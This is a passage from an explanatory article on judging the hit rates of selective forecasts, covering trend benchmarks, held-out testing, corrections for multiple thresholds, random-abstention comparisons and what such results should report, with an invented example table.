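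The signal appears to work when it agrees with the trend because the tests compared each hit rate with 50%, and prices in an uptrend usually close higher anyway. In downtrends, the price closed higher about 29% of the time whichever way the signal pointed. In uptrends, it closed higher more often after a "down" signal than after an "up" signal. Always predicting that the trend would continue would have been right on about 70% of the signal days in uptrends and downtrends. Taylor also concludes that the signal carried no information beyond the trend. Correcting for the number of tests protects against luck, but not against a benchmark that is too easy to beat.

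### Remedies and what they cost

Fixing the threshold before seeing any results prevents the forecaster from searching for one that fits them, but the chosen threshold may be a bad one. In the earlier trading example with costs, a trader who had committed to acting on only the strongest 1% of signals would have made about an eighth of the profit available at the best threshold.

Choosing the threshold on earlier data and testing it on later data lets the forecaster try many thresholds without biasing the test, but it leaves fewer forecasts to test on. Suppose a forecaster has 500 forecasts, chooses a threshold on the first 300, and then keeps a fifth of the other 200. If 23 of those 40 are right, the hit rate is 57.5%, with a 95% interval of 42–71%. The later data also give a fair test only once, because a forecaster who sees a poor result, adjusts the threshold and tests again is using them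 to choose the threshold.

The loss of data matters most for rare signals. Nikolopoulos planted a real pattern in ten years of simulated daily returns, in which 15% of any large move carried over to the next day, and kept the last 40% of the data for testing. The test detected the pattern 96% of the time when "large" meant more than one standard deviation, but only 5% of the time, the same rate at which worthless strategies pass, when it meant more than three. The test period contains only about three days with moves that large, so a filter for rare events may detect a real pattern and still be impossible to confirm.

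Correcting for the number of thresholds tried uses all the data, but makes real skill harder to prove. Pocock's calculations show that ten nested tests need a significance level of about 1% each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 58% then needs about 450 signals to prove skill, instead of 300. If the ten tests are independent, the level is 0.5% and the forecaster needs about 520 signals. The threshold methods with guarantees described earlier include a similar allowance. All these corrections work only if the count includes abandoned attempts, which is why Gencay's system records attempts automatically.

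Reporting the whole accuracy-coverage curve, with the number of forecasts at each point, lets readers see whether a good result is an isolated spike. Taylor reports how the hit rate changed with the size of break required, but only for the most significant subgroup, "down" signals in an uptrend. The hit rate was 28% on 191 days for a 5-point break, 25% on 153 days for 10 points, 26% on 106 days for 15 points and 26% on 78 days for 20 points. The result does not depend on one lucky setting, although the four sets of days largely overlap, so their hit rates would be similar to some extent anyway.

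The last remedy is to compare the threshold with random abstention at the same coverage, because abstaining at random also reduces the number of errors, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out. In the ten-case table, the five strongest signals included four of the six hits. Five cases chosen at random would include at least four hits 26% of the time, so the 80% hit rate is weak evidence that signal strength helped.

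The random comparison can also account for the search. The forecaster shuffles the strengths among the cases, repeats the search for the best threshold, and records the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, they can see how often a search over meaningless strengths does as well as the real one. If the forecasts come in bursts, the forecaster needs to shuffle whole bursts, or the test will be too easy to pass.

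### Filters with a reason behind them

In principle, a filter with a good reason behind it deserves more trust than one found by search, as forecasters often argue. Suppose that half of the filters proposed for a good reason really work, compared with one in 50 of those tried in a search. If a test passes 80% of the filters that work and 5% of those that don't, then 94% of the reasoned filters that pass will be real, but only 25% of the searched ones. The deflated Sharpe ratio also applies almost no correction to an idea written down in advance, because it counts as one trial.

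People can find a reason for almost any result after seeing it. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared predictors of share returns from peer-reviewed papers with predictors found by searching 29,000 accounting ratios. In both groups, about half of the predictive power remained after the original study period. Published predictors explained by risk or a formal economic model did worse than the other published predictors. This is good evidence that a published explanation adds little reliability, but it doesn't test reasons recorded before anyone looked at the data, since a paper's explanation may have come after its result.

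There is less evidence on ideas fixed in advance. Gencay tested one signal specified before any results were seen, as well as the trading rules that Gencay had been using in practice. Each made money from 2007 to 2016 and lost 13% from 2017 to 2025. These two failures show that an idea fixed in advance still needs a test on new data, though they don't show that such ideas are no better than ones found by searching.

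A reason for choosing a threshold deserves extra weight when a dated record shows that it came before the results, and when it implies predictions that someone can check beyond the success of that threshold. For example, if El Niño makes temperatures near Seattle more predictable, a filter based on it should also help other forecasting models, and should help in other places that El Niño affects.

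### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a selective hit rate, with an invented example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The threshold, and when it was fixed | 0.6, fixed in December 2018 |
| Everything tried before that | 12 thresholds and 3 horizons, on data from 2010 to 2018 |
| Coverage | 200 forecasts from 2,000 cases in 2019–2026 (10%) |
| Hits and interval | 116 of 200 (58%; 51–65%) |
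| Separate episodes | the 200 forecasts fall in 60 different weeks |
| Hit rate with no threshold | 1,060 of 2,000 (53%) |
| Best constant forecast on the same cases | always "up": 108 of 200 (54%) |
| Random abstention at equal coverage | 8% of random selections of 200 had at least 116 hits |
| Other thresholds | strongest fifth: 224 of 400 (56%); strongest half: 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |

The record is too weak to show that the threshold works, though it is a reason to keep forecasting with the same threshold. The hit rate is 58% and rises steadily as the threshold gets stricter, but always predicting a rise would have been right 54% of the time, which is well inside the interval around 58%. That interval is also too narrow, because the forecasts are bunched into 60 weeks.
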